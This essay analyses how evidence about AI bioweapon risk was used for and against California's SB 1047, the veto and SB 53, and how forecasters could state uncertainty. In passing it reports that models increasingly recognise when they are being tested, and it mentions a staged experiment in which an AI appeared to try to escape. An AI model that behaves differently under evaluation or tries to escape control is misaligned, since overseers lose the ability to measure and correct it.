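The same approach shows that Krishnan's "proven wrong" was mistaken, because even someone who thought AGI was very near should have expected the summer of 2025 to pass without it. If Kokotajlo's forecast meant a 50 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2027, spread evenly over the 43 months from June 2024, there was about an 80 per cent chance that AGI would not have arrived by August 2025 (0.5^(14/43)) and a 62 per cent chance that it would not have arrived by December 2026.

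A fair score also needs many forecasts about different things. Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Saunders had all worked at OpenAI and forecast the same event, so if 2027 ends without AGI, that will be closer to one miss than to three.

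## How opponents used the evidence gap and what it cost in policy

California's politicians had to decide on SB 1047 in the late summer of 2024, before anyone could check the advocates' forecasts. The best-known controlled studies of chatbots and bioweapons had found no significant effect, and some of the bill's opponents used this evidence gap effectively. But most of the opposition was about cost, liability and open-source software, and Governor Gavin Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest models. The lack of evidence probably did the bill some harm, but there is very little sign that exaggerated warnings did.

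### From two footnotes to a letter

On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Scott Wiener, the bill's author, urging the legislature to set the bill aside for further study. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons resulting from advanced models, and cited the paper on open models by Kapoor and colleagues in a footnote to that sentence (House Science Committee, 2024).

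In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues cited the January studies by RAND and OpenAI as both finding that a language model "does not significantly increase access to information" needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. This describes OpenAI's study fairly well but not RAND's, in which judges scored attack plans. Kapoor and colleagues added that access to information might not be a major barrier to such attacks anyway, which they considered more important.

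The claim had become broader by the time it reached Sacramento. It began with null results from two small trials of 2023 models. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research was "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" of open models, which does not rule out a large risk. Lofgren treated this lack of research as a lack of evidence of harm, and applied it to advanced models in general, open or closed. Her sentence was literally true, since nobody was known to have caused mass casualties with a model. But SB 1047 was aimed at models that companies had not yet built, and the absence of past harm is weak evidence about those.

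The paper's 25 authors were mostly academics and nonprofit researchers, but they included people from Meta and from Mozilla's AI company. Meta and Mozilla both opposed the bill. Kapoor and colleagues listed these affiliations, but Lofgren's footnote did not mention them.

She was more careful with the NTIA's report, accurately telling Wiener that the agency had advised against restricting open weights "at this time" and wanted active monitoring. But she presented this as a sign that current evidence counted against the bill's precautions, when the agency had found too little evidence to decide either way.

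Only a small part of her three-page letter was about evidence. She also argued that tests and standards for dangerous abilities were too immature to base legislation on, that liability would make companies stop releasing open models, and that no entrepreneur would build on a model whose developer could switch it off. She liked the bill's protections for whistleblowers and its plan for a public computing cluster.

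### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered four days later. He objected to the word "existential", since the bill was about dangers such as engineered pathogens and cyberattacks on the electric grid. His evidence on biology was a *New York Times* column, a Bloomberg news story, statements by OpenAI and Anthropic, and guidance from the federal standards agency, NIST. He quoted an unnamed expert who had tested a model and thought such tools had improved enormously in a year. He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who had worked on the 2023 hackathon, as expecting that AI would soon be able to create new pathogens.

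None of this evidence came from a controlled comparison, and Wiener did not mention the two controlled comparisons that Lofgren's source had cited. He cited OpenAI's worries from a March 2023 document but not the result of the controlled study the company had since run. Wiener wrote that experts had "shown" that models were rapidly approaching a dangerous level of ability in building biological weapons. No one had shown this by August 2024, although expert testimony has some value and Casagrande's repeated testing had found real improvement over a year.

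There was a stronger argument for the bill that did not depend on overstated evidence. The core of the bill was a duty to test models, and someone who thinks the evidence is thin has a good reason to want tests. Wiener made a version of this point when he wrote that waiting for complete standards would mean never legislating.

He also corrected Lofgren on several facts. NIST had published draft guidance in July, and the legislature was dealing with deepfakes and discrimination in separate bills. His claim that the bill clearly exempted models outside a developer's control from the shutdown requirement was weaker. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), which mostly defends the bill, found the wording at that stage ambiguous. Legislators fixed it in the final amendments.

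Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, was much less careful in answering the House Democrats later that month. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi wrote that AI systems "have already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons", without saying which systems or how anyone had measured the help. Neither the 2023 hackathon nor the January studies had shown this. A sceptical legislator who knew the January studies would have had good reason to distrust the rest of the letter, including its sound reply that society need not wait for perfect information before reducing a risk.

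### What the other opponents argued

Few opponents besides Lofgren cited research on misuse. The trade association Chamber of Progress (2024) told state senators in a March letter that the bill forced developers to write "speculative fiction" about threats with no basis in reality. The association cited no study, although RAND and OpenAI had published their null results six weeks earlier. Most of the letter was about start-ups and competition.

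On 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, sent Wiener 14 pages about start-up costs, perjury, civil liability, vague definitions, open source, the US Constitution and Chinese competition. The firm called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil" on the grounds that federal law already forbids people to make biological weapons, and did not argue that chatbots were no help in making them.

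The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected to the precautionary principle itself. The signers also disliked the threshold of $100 million in training costs. Because computing gets cheaper so quickly, they wrote, a competitor could match a regulated model six months after it was trained without being regulated.

Eight groups, including R Street and Chamber of Progress, signed a joint letter published by the trade association NetChoice (2024). They called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical" and cited new academic research concluding that language models cannot learn independently and so pose no existential threat. That research is about what models might do by themselves, so it has little bearing on the danger the signers had just dismissed, which was what a person might do with a model.

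Business groups mostly did not challenge the evidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and cited Lofgren's letter, saying it shared many of her concerns. The software industry group SIIA (2024) opened with concerns about innovation, California's economy and national security. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed that work on AI safety was "critical" but criticized the bill's liability rules, customer checks and shutdown requirements.

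Members of Congress pressed the evidence argument hardest. On 15 August Lofgren and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the state's AI bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes them as saying that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical dangers. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that there was "simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law.

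| Opponent | Main objections | Did they say evidence of the danger was lacking? | Research they cited for that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Competition, start-ups, liability for other people's misuse | Yes | None |
| R Street Institute coalition | Precautionary principle, compliance costs, threshold, open source | No | None |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Start-up costs, liability, vagueness, open source, China | No | None |
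| Lofgren (House Science Committee) | Immature standards, open source, California's economy | Yes | Kapoor and colleagues; the NTIA |
| Lofgren and Eshoo | Open source, market concentration, China, federal role | Yes | A paper on "emergent" abilities; testimony to a House hearing |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Premature rules, open source, small businesses | Only by citing Lofgren | None |
| NetChoice and seven others | Regulating development instead of misuse, compliance costs | Yes | A study of whether models learn independently |

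No one in the table cited the RAND or OpenAI study directly. The studies entered the debate only through a footnote in which Lofgren cited a paper that discusses them in its own footnote.

In these letters, the closest anyone came to using a specific exaggeration against the bill was a footnote in which Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that statistical analysis had debunked a report of "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. The phrase came from Microsoft researchers who had studied GPT-4, not from people campaigning for precautionary rules. The paper that Lofgren and Eshoo cited was also about a different question, whether new abilities really appear suddenly as models grow or only seem to because of how researchers score the tests.

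### What Newsom said in his veto

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He wrote that regulating only the most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill did not account for where a company used its model and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

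Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted but "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He cited no study, and he rejected the strongest form of the opponents' argument, disagreeing with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He agreed with Wiener that the state must not wait for a catastrophe. He wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which sounds more like a well-founded forecast than proof of past harm. His own warning about small models was a prediction for which he gave no evidence.

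The House members may still have influenced Newsom. Lofgren had told Wiener that she supported AI rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words in his veto message to describe the work of the US AI Safety Institute. He or his staff may have taken them from the congressional letters, although officials do borrow phrases without being persuaded by the argument. Twelve days before the veto, he had said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024).

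Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, treat Newsom and the House members as part of a broad coalition that wanted strong evidence before strong rules. They argue that industries facing regulation have often used such demands to delay it. They illustrate this by asking readers to guess who wrote three passages, which come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the House members' letter, and a 1990 paper against action on climate change.

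The comparison is unfair to Lofgren. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the tobacco industry was denying it. In August 2024 nobody had comparable evidence about chatbots and bioweapons. It is also unfair to Newsom, because Casper and colleagues quote a passage from his message that leaves out his statement that the state should not wait for a catastrophe.

Their main argument is better. They think it is self-defeating to demand strong evidence before passing rules meant to produce evidence, since companies control much of the information and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. SB 1047's testing, auditing and disclosure requirements were partly meant to produce evidence, but its liability provisions were not, and a legislator could reasonably have wanted more evidence for those.

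### Other explanations for the veto

The bill had strong support in the legislature. The legal database IRIS Merlin records that the state senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. The assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, three weeks after Lofgren's first letter, and the senate then approved the amended version by 30 to 9. Senate opposition rose from one vote to nine even though Wiener had just weakened the bill, which suggests that the summer's campaign had some effect, but the totals are not evidence of which argument worked. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of both houses, or 54 of the assembly's 80 members, six more than had voted for the bill.

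Lobbying is an obvious alternative explanation for the veto. In December 2024, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told an audience that a venture capitalist should have a voice in such debates but not lead them, and added, "But in that case I was actually driving the conversation" (Fortune, 2024). Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* observed that the House members' arguments seemed to echo those of Meta and of investors such as Marc Andreessen. After the veto, Andreessen thanked Newsom for siding with economic growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline".

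Supporters of the bill also lobbied. More than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter for it, and Elon Musk supported it. Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Newsom said in an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that the bill was one of those rare ones where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were.

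Newsom's own words better support economic fear as a reason for the veto. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said at a technology conference on 17 September. He opened the veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Rivalry with China is a weaker explanation because Newsom did not mention it in the message, although Andreessen Horowitz, Lofgren and Eshoo had raised it.

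Opponents also did damage by misdescribing the bill. Brookings found that some had said developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use of a model, or could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Neither claim was true, but Wiener changed the bill partly in response. He replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with the more familiar legal standard of "reasonable care", and he dropped the penalty of perjury.

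Brookings thought the most important amendment was a different one, which let the attorney general sue only if a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. Anthropic, whose chief executive had given the Senate its best-known warning about AI and bioweapons, had asked for this change, and the bill therefore lost much of its force.

If no advocate had ever exaggerated, RAND and OpenAI would still have published null results, and Lofgren could have sent the same letter. If the January studies had found a large effect, Lofgren would have had to drop a sentence or two, but the objections about start-ups, liability and open source would have stood, and so would Newsom's objection to the threshold. Overstatement could have hurt the bill indirectly by making politicians less willing to give its supporters the benefit of the doubt, but neither the letters nor the veto message contains such a complaint.

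The evidence argument became more prominent after the veto. In December, Casado argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should not create new rules for AI until they understood its marginal risks compared with existing computer systems. His firm had not made this argument in its 14-page document in August. The firm seems to have adopted a respectable argument for a position it already held, much as ITIF had in April.

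### A weaker law after stronger evidence

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to produce the analysis he had found missing. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. In their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), the experts wrote that the evidence that models contribute to weapons risks from novices had grown since the veto, and even in the three months since their draft.

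Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with trade secrets removed, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It protects employees who reveal serious dangers. Companies that break these rules face civil penalties, but the law creates no new liability for harm that a model causes. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) said the law would help the state monitor and respond to such incidents. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor called it a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. Most of it took effect in January 2026.

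So the veto set supporters of regulation back about a year, and they lost the duty of reasonable care and the liability behind it. If a lack of evidence had been the main obstacle to the stricter bill, stronger evidence should have made it easier to bring those provisions back. Wiener instead passed a law without the parts that companies had fought hardest. That fits the lobbying and economic explanations better, though he may have decided not to risk a second veto.

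The new evidence was also much like the old. On the day of the signing, the California Governor's Office (2025) praised the experts' "empirical, science-based analysis". On biological weapons, that analysis drew largely on AI companies' own reports and on o3's score in the written virology test. Wiener had relied on company statements and experts' impressions in 2024, and by 2025 there were more of them, based on better tests. The first large laboratory trial with novices was only beginning that summer, and California did not wait for the kind of proof that Lofgren had seemed to want.

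According to Wiener's office, SB 53 also wrote into law safety promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntarily. Roll Call reported that Wiener had complained after the veto that such commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". The new law passed with votes from both parties. Politicians who had dismissed safety warnings as false alarms would have had little reason to support it.

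### Did anyone stop listening?

American voters were still worried about AI in the summer of 2024. Gandhi cited polls in which 77 per cent of likely California voters backed SB 1047 and 86 per cent of voters nationally thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The exact figures deserve some caution, because Gandhi was campaigning for the bill and poll answers depend on how the questions are worded.

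These figures make it unlikely that the warnings of 2023 left the public indifferent, but they do not measure trust in the people who gave them. Someone can fear AI because of a lost job or a fake video and still think the experts who testified in 2023 exaggerated. The figures also do not show whether concern would have been higher, or led to laws sooner, if advocates had been more careful.

No survey seems to have asked the same people in 2023 and again in 2025 how much they trusted AI safety researchers, which would directly measure any loss of credibility from the warnings of 2023. An experiment would be better, but there doesn't seem to be one for those warnings either. Researchers could show half of a large sample an accurate account of an overstated warning, then ask everyone how seriously they took a new one. Drafts of the veto message, or interviews with the staff who wrote it, might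 show whether Newsom's office knew of the January studies, but none has come to light.

In *The State of American AI Policy*, opponents Casado, Midha and Torenberg (August 2025) discussed how American policy had moved from talk of a pause to talk of winning a race. They complained that people had wrongly equated open source with nuclear risk, a comparison Hinton had made in Toronto, so they had noticed the exaggerations. But they singled out China's rapid progress as the cause of the change.

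Among legislators, Lofgren has come closest to saying that evidence determined her position. She and Eshoo wrote that they had reached their view largely by consulting the Science Committee's expert staff. On the day of the veto, she repeated in the House Science Committee's *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that rules for AI risk should rest on "empirical data", and added that the federal government should write them. She did not say in any of these statements that she had once believed the advocates and felt misled.

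## How advocates could have stated their uncertainty

The safety advocates' own documents already included many of the critics' objections, but legislators and reporters mostly saw abstracts, opening statements and headlines, which left out the qualifications.

In the sentences people were likely to quote, advocates needed to distinguish present models from future ones, name the baseline, give a probability range and a date, say how good the evidence was, and state what result would change their minds. They also needed to publicise null results before their opponents did.

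### Two sentences from 2023, rewritten

Gopal and colleagues ended their abstract by saying that releasing the weights of more capable future models, however well safeguarded, "will trigger the proliferation of capabilities sufficient to acquire pandemic agents". They could instead have written the passage below. The figures in italics are illustrative, and nobody proposed them in 2023.

> Seventeen people posing as bioterrorists questioned a copy of Llama 2 with its safeguards removed, and it rarely refused to help. None learned enough to obtain the virus they asked about. We had no comparison group using only the internet, so we do not know whether Llama 2 adds to the danger. If developers keep releasing the weights of their best models, we think there is about a 30 per cent chance (range 10 to 60) that by the end of 2026 one of those models will raise novices' success rate at harmless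 but comparable laboratory work by at least 10 percentage points over the internet alone. This estimate is our judgement from the trend in AI, and our experiment did not test it. We would lower it if the best closed models, with their safeguards removed, raised novices' success rate by less than 10 points.

The first three sentences are about the model the researchers tested. The original abstract reported that some participants got nearly all the key information, but readers had to reach the results section to learn that nobody got enough. The rewritten forecast replaces "will", which leaves no room for doubt, with a probability, and replaces "capabilities sufficient" with something researchers can measure.

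The last sentence would have committed the authors to lowering their estimate after the 2025 laboratory trial, which made a gain that large unlikely. Because they would have promised this in advance, lowering the estimate would not have meant conceding defeat.

The hackathon paper also reported a null result that deserved more attention. The researchers trained the altered model further on published virology papers, and it did not become noticeably more accurate or capable. This was slight evidence that the fine-tuning Hinton later warned about might not be easy.

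Amodei's written warning of "a substantial risk" within two to three years, if nobody put guardrails in place, needed less work. A fuller version, again with illustrative figures in italics, might read:

> Our experts think today's models help a would-be attacker slightly more than a search engine does, but we have not yet run that comparison. If nobody adds safeguards, we think there is about a 25 per cent chance (range 10 to 50) that by July 2026 a model will supply all the specialist knowledge missing from textbooks and Google. We would count that as having happened if biologists using the model could write plans in which outside experts found no fatal mistake. We have low confidence in this estimate because we are extrapolating from tests that outsiders cannot check. If models have not improved on those tests by mid-2025, we will tell you we think the risk is lower.

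The opening restores Anthropic's judgement about current models, which Amodei had left out. A calendar date is also harder for a newspaper to shorten than "two to three years". The date comes from counting three years from the hearing.

The definition of success would have let people check the forecast. The Mythos Preview trial suggests that the event did not happen by the deadline, but an advocate who gave it a 25 per cent chance would have lost little credibility.

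Nobody in 2023 had any way to calculate 25 per cent, but "substantial" was a guess too, and listeners could not tell what probability it meant. The new version takes about a minute to read aloud, which is short enough for Senate testimony.

Similarly, in August 2024 Wiener could have told Lofgren about the null results himself and presented them as a reason for the testing his bill required.

### Likelihood and confidence are different things

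The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, reports how likely an outcome is separately from how much confidence it has in that estimate. For example, someone might estimate a 50 per cent chance of heads for both a fair coin and a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed, but with great confidence for the fair coin and very little for the bent one. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the rules in a guidance note for IPCC authors.

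Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. It depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far the evidence and the experts agree. A Canadian assessment uses the same system. According to its guide, changingclimate.ca's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, evidence is generally strongest when several independent lines of good research point the same way. The authors must also explain how they arrived at each key finding.

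Likelihood has its own terms, each defined by a percentage. In a table by Verma, Howgego and Padma, "likely" means more than 66 per cent, "very likely" more than 90, "unlikely" less than 33 and "exceptionally unlikely" less than 1. On this scale, Amodei's spoken remark that biological risks were "likely to come in two to three years" would have meant at least a two-in-three chance. His written phrase, "substantial risk", isn't on the scale. Either statement would have warranted only low confidence, because the evidence came from one company's private tests.

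People may misunderstand probability terms even when the terms have fixed definitions. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports on a study that asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries what the IPCC's terms meant. Only 27 per cent interpreted them as the panel intended, rising to 40 per cent when the terms appeared with their percentages. People tended to read the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the panel meant. An advocate who calls a catastrophe "unlikely", meaning a 2 per cent chance, may therefore sound far more alarmed than intended, so the safest course is to give the number.

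### How the International AI Safety Reports grade evidence

After the Bletchley Park summit, governments asked independent experts to review the research on AI risks, where the evidence is much thinner than in climate science. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), lists the signs of a good source, including original work, fair discussion of objections, clear methods, openness about limitations and influence among scientists. None of these requires a control group, and influence among scientists would have counted in favour of the MIT classroom exercise, which other researchers cited repeatedly.

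The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 sorted risks by the strength of the evidence. It described some harms as "already well established", including scams and sexual images made without consent, and said evidence for others, such as biological attacks, was "gradually emerging". It also reported where experts disagreed. Some thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI within several years, others thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought the stakes justified attention.

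The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered evidence up to 5 December 2024. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced much stronger results from its o3 model, and Bengio added a note reminding readers that AI had advanced since the experts finished writing. Critics who cited the January 2024 studies as evidence about later models could have added a similar note.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues said more about the kind of evidence behind each risk. They judged the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for security flaws in software, while warnings about future capabilities relied on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Each section also listed gaps in the evidence. On biological weapons, they wrote that developers "could not exclude the possibility" that new models would help novices, which a careful reader would not mistake for a finding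 that the models did help.

Neither edition grades its findings on fixed scales like the IPCC's. The lack of a scale is noticeable in the 2026 edition's outlook for AI up to 2030, which calls it plausible that progress will slow or stop, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically. Almost any outcome would fit, so a legislator learns little about what to prepare for. The edition partly makes up for this by including forecasts and four scenarios developed with other organisations.

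### If-then commitments

Legislators don't have to agree on a probability if they can agree on what to do when a warning sign appears. A town might decide to close its floodgates if the river reaches four metres. Residents can accept this whether or not they expect a flood, because the gates stay open while the river is low. In an if-then commitment, an AI developer similarly promises to add a particular safeguard if tests show that a model has a particular ability.

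Bengio distinguished between company and government frameworks that require safeguards when new evidence of risk appears and those that require evidence of safety before a release. The two kinds lead to different decisions when test results are inconclusive, as they were for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could have released the model without extra safeguards under the first kind, but not under the second.

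Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, though most efforts to manage AI risks remained voluntary. The hard part is choosing the threshold. The Future Society's was too low, and the one in Anthropic's 2025 planning experiment may have been too high for anyone to reach.

For the bioweapon warnings, a better rule might have required developers to keep a model's weights closed if the model raised novices' success at harmless laboratory tasks by, for example, 10 percentage points. The models in the 2025 trial would not have triggered that restriction. The rule would have given sceptics some protection against a premature ban while giving advocates a restriction ready in case the results changed.

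The value of a commitment depends on the quality of its tests. Bengio and colleagues warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Laboratory trials are also too slow to keep up with new models. A workable rule would probably use quicker computer-based tests as the trigger and laboratory trials to check that those tests are valid.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

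Scientists and officials often leave out uncertainty because they fear people will trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested that fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a single number, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

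On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when the text mentioned no uncertainty, 4.31 when it gave the range and 3.51 when it used the vague sentence. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Trust in the writers of the official report was almost the same with the range (4.58) as without it (4.55), but the vague sentence lowered it to 4.19.

The researchers combined four experiments and found that expressing uncertainty as a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a vague statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article on the BBC News website. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the unemployment rate of 3.9% did not significantly change their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

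Those ranges were narrow, but one experiment used a very wide one. Participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and trusted the number about as much as people who saw no range. Trust fell when the researchers omitted the central figure or wrote the uncertainty as "±99,000", so it seems best to give a central estimate and spell out the range, as the rewritten sentences do.

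The researchers also tested immigration, a politically contested subject. People with negative attitudes towards immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the range much as everyone else did. This is encouraging for advocates speaking to a divided audience.

But all these numbers described the present or the recent past, and most came from official sources. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe come from people whose motives are disputed, and no statistical office can later publish the right answer. When Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) began studying trust during the COVID-19 pandemic, they were unsure how far the earlier findings applied even there. The results on format probably carry over better than the exact numbers, because readers have to make sense of a range whatever its subject.

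### Do false alarms weaken later warnings?

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested this with a game in which 354 psychology students ran a road maintenance company. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing exceeded 20 per cent, so even good advice would often lead players to salt on nights that stayed above freezing.

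According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), students were less likely to follow advice to salt roads when 38 of 56 recommendations were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were. According to the researchers' more guarded abstract, very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions.

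Evidence from real disasters is mixed. Simmons and Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* and estimated that otherwise similar tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action such as sheltering.

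People's beliefs about past warnings may matter more than how accurate those warnings were. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* reports a survey of 997 residents of the Kyushu region of Japan. Their beliefs about how often flood warnings had been false were not significantly related to the actual rate, but those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. Lim and colleagues, however, found that people in the United States who perceived more false alarms were more likely to protect themselves.

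If the Japanese pattern holds for AI, a reputation for false alarms could hurt advocates even if few of their forecasts had failed. Publishing forecasts with dates and results would at least give advocates a record to cite.

Weather is a favorable case, though, because people see many forecasts and soon learn what happened. Volcanoes are a closer comparison, since major eruptions are rare and evacuations are expensive. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* describes the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano for a feared eruption that did not come. People later judged the evacuation justified, whereas failures to warn before other eruptions brought lasting criticism. The paper suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk instead of as predictions that an eruption will happen.

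Everyone agrees that volcanoes erupt, but people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe have no past AI catastrophe to change their minds, and they may treat a year without one as confirmation of their doubts. None of these studies shows how quickly such an audience loses patience with warnings.

### Would careful warnings have been too weak?

After her search for failed predictions, Hastings-Woodhouse advised people who forecast dates for AI to emphasise their uncertainty. One commenter replied that urgent political action is very hard to get if every message is hedged. The commenter thought that overconfidence damaged credibility mainly with technical people, and that the public and policymakers mattered more. The commenter also thought it better to state their own estimate of the chance of extinction, about 90 per cent, because many people would accept a 10 per cent chance.

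*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared flat advice with stated probabilities. Students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. In one version protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the chance of a loss exceeded 75 per cent. Without a forecast for each round, most players took the risk.

When protection was the right choice, players who saw the probability bought it 88 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for players who saw only an instruction to buy it. False alarms made both groups less willing to act on later warnings, especially the group that saw only instructions. In a follow-up, explaining how the instructions were calculated did not make up for leaving out the probability.

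Flat advice worked slightly better than probabilities only when the right choice was to carry on as usual (86 per cent against 81). Probabilities worked better when the right choice was to do something new and costly, which is what advocates were asking of governments in 2023.

The commenter was right that vague statements that a figure might be higher or lower reduce trust, and an advocate who says only that the future is uncertain gives a legislator no reason to act. But a number with a range isn't vague in this way, and someone who believes the chance is 90 per cent should say so.

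The worry about small probabilities is harder to answer. Bolton and Katok's players had to act on chances above 75 per cent, while a legislator may hear of a 10 per cent chance or less. The road-salting game is somewhat closer to the legislator's situation, since protection was worthwhile at any chance above 20 per cent. But those players knew exactly what salting and freezing would cost them. An advocate who gives a low probability should therefore also state both the possible loss and the cost of the precaution. Clark's preference for a few measures that make sense in any future would help too, because a cheap precaution is justified at a lower probability.

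Credibility among specialists is also more connected to politics than the commenter supposed. If the committee staff whom Lofgren and Eshoo consulted on SB 1047 stop trusting a source, the members they advise will probably stop trusting it too.

Short public messages have less room for qualifications, but the important ones can still fit. In the same discussion, a researcher complained that a popular account's description of their experiment implied that an AI model had really tried to escape. Another commenter replied that the post quoted the researcher almost word for word and left out only that the researchers had set up the situation, as any short summary would. But readers needed that fact most, and the account could have included it by adding the four words "in a staged test".
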